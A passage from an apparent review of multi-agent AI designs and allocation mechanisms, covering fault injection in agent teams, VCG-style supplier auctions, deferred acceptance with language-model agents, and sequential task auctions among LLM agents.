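For some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the required evidence had not arrived intact. In one run, the verifier accepted a message with three evidence fields missing, and the team failed the task although its answer matched the expected one. This standard suits users who need to check the evidence, but it understates the teams' performance for users who only want the answer.

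One agent still makes the final decision in the flat design, so the experiment is better evidence for duplicate routes than for removing the planner. Checking the evidence and fetching it again can also help. In a smaller test, the researchers corrupted the evidence that the worker handed over, and the sequential team failed all 18 runs. When the team could check the evidence and fetch it again, it succeeded in all 18. If the fault also corrupted the new copy, the sequential team failed every time, while the flat team still succeeded unless the fault reached its direct link as well. Recovery also mattered more than the choice of planner in the tests of PANDA.

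The direct link did little to reduce silent failures, which gave no warning when the fault occurred. Among runs with complete records, 16.6% of the flat teams' runs and 17.6% of the sequential teams' runs failed this way. The flat teams had far fewer failures of other kinds, so silent failures made up about half of their total. Most silent failures involved a message that looked normal but had missing or altered content.

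Changing the model helped much less than changing the design. In matched runs, 0.2% to 4.5% of failed tasks succeeded with a different model, while 19.3% to 27.0% succeeded after switching to the flat design.

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which every agent answers the same question, then revises its answer after seeing its neighbours' answers. In each round, each agent had a fixed chance of giving a random answer. Teams with more agents and more links kept more of their accuracy. In one comparison with equal numbers of agents and links, a hierarchical layout withstood errors better than a centralised one. A hierarchy had no such advantage in the fault-injection study, where only one worker gathered the evidence. A team's reliability therefore depends less on the name of its layout than on whether it has another source for whatever goes missing.

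### Suppliers with start-up costs

Those teams had no reason to lie to one another. *Market-Based Task Allocation Mechanisms for Limited-Capacity Suppliers* (Dash, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2007) compared a central auction with an order book for profit-seeking suppliers, such as power stations or owners of computing centres. In the model, supplier $i$ pays $f_i$ to start up and $u_i$ for each unit it produces, and can produce at most $c_i$ units. Only the supplier knows these three numbers. The goal is to meet a fixed demand at the lowest total cost.

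The central mechanism extends VCG. Each supplier reports its three numbers, and the auctioneer finds the cheapest way to meet the demand. It does this by adding one supplier at a time. Let $C(i,d)$ be the lowest cost of producing $d$ units with the first $i$ suppliers. Supplier $i$ either produces nothing or produces some amount $x$ up to its capacity, so

$$C(i,d) = \min\left\{\,C(i-1,d),\;\; \min_{1\le x\le c_i}\big[\,C(i-1,d-x) + f_i + u_i x\,\big]\right\}$$

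For 15 suppliers and a demand of 2,400 units, the auctioneer has to fill in about 36,000 values, which is easy for a computer.

Under ordinary VCG payments, a supplier could overstate its capacity and win work it cannot finish. Dash and colleagues therefore base the payment on what the supplier actually delivers and add a penalty for falling short. They prove that honest reports are then best for every supplier, so the auctioneer always finds the cheapest allocation.

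In the decentralised version, suppliers and buyers post offers in an order book. Each buyer wants an exact quantity and trades only when suppliers' offers cover its whole order. A supplier has to set its price before it knows how much it will sell. A supplier that pays 100 to start up and 1.50 per unit has an average cost of 3.50 per unit if it sells 50 units and 2.50 if it sells 100. The traders made random offers within limits, as in Gode and Sunder's work. Each supplier guessed how much it would sell, worked out its average cost per unit and asked a random price above that.

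The experiment used 2,000 simulations at each level of demand and compared the cost of production with the lowest possible cost. With three buyers and three suppliers, the order book's efficiency averaged 86% and fell to 67% at the worst level of demand. With 15 of each, it averaged 83% and fell to 53%.

Much of the loss came from starting up too many suppliers. Suppose buyers want 100 units in total, and either of two suppliers with the costs above could produce them all. Using one supplier would cost 250, but splitting the orders between both would cost 350. The central auctioneer avoids this because it allocates all the orders together. The order book did worst when demand was low and a few suppliers could have met it. It improved as demand approached total capacity, when nearly every supplier had to start up anyway.

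Average efficiency had almost no correlation with market size, ranging from 64% to 89% in markets with between two and 20 traders on each side. Extra traders reduce the loss from misreporting in an ordinary double auction, but they do not stop the orders from spreading over too many suppliers.

The experiment compares a proven optimum with traders who have no strategy, so it may exaggerate how much efficiency is lost by decentralising. Dash and colleagues plausibly expect better-informed traders to do better than random ones, but language models in the replication of Smith's double auction fell well short of the efficiency that random programs had achieved in similar markets. An operator would usually still have to run the order book.

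Markets can also be judged by more than production cost. The European project CATNETS used both technical and economic measures to compare a central auction with a decentralised market for computing grids, which pool many owners' machines. Its final evaluation, *Performance Evaluation* by Buss, Catalano and colleagues (2007), combines these measures in what the project called a metrics pyramid.

### Matching language-model agents in pairs

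Some allocations do not use prices. When job seekers are matched with companies, for example, each side has preferences about the other. A matching is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. In an unstable matching, at least one such pair exists and has a reason to break its existing agreements.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, always finds a stable matching if everyone reports honestly. A central program collects the job seekers' rankings and then works as follows:

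1. It sends each job seeker's application to the company at the top of their list.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. The program sends each rejected applicant to the next company on their list. A company can drop the applicant it has kept if a better one arrives.
4. The matches become final when there are no more applications to send.

Because acceptances stay provisional until the end, a job seeker loses nothing by applying to a favourite company first. Job seekers therefore always do best by ranking companies honestly.

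Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared this procedure with free negotiation among language models. Five agents on one side had to find partners among five on the other. The 30 settings combined two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), five sets of preferences and three stories (a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places). The researchers ran every market 100 times in each setting.

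Negotiations lasted up to 30 rounds. In the passive version, software paired the agents at random in each round, and each pair could talk or agree to match. In the active version, the agents on the applying side chose whom to contact.

Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Passive negotiation never did so in more than 60% of trials. Active negotiation did better, but mostly stayed below 70%.

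In three settings, however, active negotiation did as well as deferred acceptance. In the job market, Gemini's agents reached stable matchings in 99% and 100% of trials with two of the five sets of preferences. In high-school admissions, GPT-5.2's agents reached them in 100% of trials with one of the same two sets. In one of these sets, every company ranks the applicants in the same order. Negotiation may have worked because, with both sets, honest applications in order of preference would lead to a stable matching even if companies had to make their acceptances final at once. With the other three sets, an early acceptance can prevent a better match.

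Active negotiation is a fairer comparison with central allocation than passive negotiation, which is a weak example of a decentralised market. In passive negotiation, a central program paired the agents, so they could not choose whom to talk to. An agent had a one-in-five chance of meeting a particular partner in any round, and could miss that partner for several rounds while others made agreements.

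Deferred acceptance also had an advantage that had little to do with the matching rule. Only the five applicants made decisions, and the program applied the other side's true preferences. In the negotiations, all ten agents were language models, and any of them could make a mistake. The gap might have been smaller if both sides had submitted rankings.

The applicants usually ranked their options truthfully when that was their best strategy. For the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with an earlier experiment on people, 95% of the models' rankings under deferred acceptance were truthful, versus about 55% of the human participants'. Under a simpler rule, in which applicants choose in a random order, the models were truthful at least 99% of the time.

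Honesty is also the best policy under top trading cycles, a more complicated rule that lets applicants exchange their priorities at different companies, but Gemini's agents mostly gave truthful rankings only 70% to 90% of the time. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the results were efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the rule or overthought their strategy.

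Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. GPT-5.2 also ran with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons first might negotiate better or follow complicated rules more reliably.

### Agents that buy and resell a task

Instead of using an orchestrator to assign each step of a job, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google DeepMind paper from October 2026, use a chain of sales. An agent buys the unfinished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the customer's reward. Each agent's profit is

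$$P_{\text{in}} - c - P_{\text{out}}$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ is the price it paid, $c$ is the cost of running its model, and $P_{\text{in}}$ is the resale price or, for the last agent, the reward.

One simulation concerns translation. Suppose a customer will pay $1 to have a French text translated into Korean, and the cheapest route goes through Spanish and English. The costs below come from the simulation, but the prices are illustrative.

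| Agent | Pays | Cost of its step | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to Spanish | $0.70 | $0.01 | $0.80 | $0.09 |
| Spanish to English | $0.80 | $0.01 | $0.90 | $0.09 |
| English to Korean | $0.90 | $0.02 | $1.00 | $0.08 |

Prices determine this route, without a planner. An agent that translates directly from French to English at a cost of $0.50 could sell the English text for $0.90. It would therefore pay at most $0.40 for the French text, and it loses to the bid of $0.70. A platform still has to run the auction at every step, choose the highest bidder and transfer the money.

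### Why the chain needs rival buyers

The chain breaks down if an agent has no rival. Suppose only one agent can translate from English to Korean. It can buy the English text for almost nothing, so the agent that translates from Spanish to English no longer recovers its cost of $0.01 and stops buying the Spanish text. With no buyer for the Spanish text, the task stays in French. The simulated market collapsed this way when there was only one agent for each step.

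Second-price auctions are an expensive solution. A buyer without a rival pays nothing, so the chain collapses as before unless the platform makes up the seller's income. This subsidy reached $0.88 for a single sale in the simulation. Earlier work by Chang and colleagues avoided the subsidy by assuming that every agent has an exact copy, which makes the two highest bids equal. But the winner then earns no profit, so its owner has no reason to take part.

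Gemp and colleagues use first-price auctions among agents that are similar but not identical. Fradkin and Krishnan had found that language models predict their own success and costs poorly, so a small neural network sets each agent's bids instead. It learns from past sales what a task is worth to the agent and what fraction of that value to bid.

When each step had two agents and costs varied by up to 50% in either direction, the market worked with two of the four learning methods. It worked with all four when each step had four agents. The simplest successful method, mirror descent, lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss.

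### The market against one central agent

The researchers also tested the market on two kinds of research question, News Market and HotpotQA. In News Market, publisher agents searched separate collections of invented documents, and a sales agent wrote the answer. In HotpotQA, ten agents each held one paragraph and three others competed to answer. The central alternative was a single agent that planned its own searches, one step at a time. All the market's agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

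| System | News Market, success | News Market, cost per task | HotpotQA, success | HotpotQA, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.10¢ | 85.0% | 0.34¢ |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.05¢ | 58.0% | 0.29¢ |
| One agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.03¢ | 84.8% | 0.04¢ |
| One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.06¢ | 91.2% | 1.68¢ |

In News Market, the best version of the market came close to the larger model's performance at about a tenth of the cost. In HotpotQA, it only matched a single agent using the same small model and cost about eight times as much. However, each paragraph-reading agent saw only its own paragraph, while the single agent could see all ten titles and choose what to read. The market may therefore be more useful when different owners hold the information and will not share it freely.

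How agents learned to bid mattered at least as much as using a market. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did worse than the single small-model agent on both kinds of question. It compares the profit from each bid with the agent's average past profit. Profits are large early on, when rivals bid low, but once competition increases, even a sensible winning bid earns less than the old average. PPO then penalises that bid, and the agent learns to bid too low.

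The market in these tests was also less decentralised than its chain of sales suggests. Before each auction, a central language model, the assessor, rated how useful every agent would be, and the agents based their bids on these ratings. In News Market, its instructions were to rate the sales agent near zero until the others had found the necessary facts, so the assessor did part of an orchestrator's planning. It also accounted for almost all of the market's cost in HotpotQA, where the agents cost only 0.02¢ per task.

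A third test, on competition mathematics, compared the market with an orchestrator that followed a fixed prompt. In the market, agents bid to write a solution, check it or improve it, and a submitting agent could outbid them to hand in the current answer. The market solved 74.8% of the problems and the orchestrator 72.6%, a statistically significant difference. Both made about one improvement for every four problems. However, the market's agents had learned from earlier problems and the orchestrator had not, so a central controller trained on the same problems might have matched the market. The same objection applies to the research questions.

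Gemp and colleagues did not test malicious bidding or collusion. Both could be serious because this market depends on competition at every step. If the only two buyers of the English text agreed not to outbid each other, they would act as a single buyer, and the agents before them would again lose their income. One owner could have the same effect by running both buyers under different names, and the market would still appear competitive.
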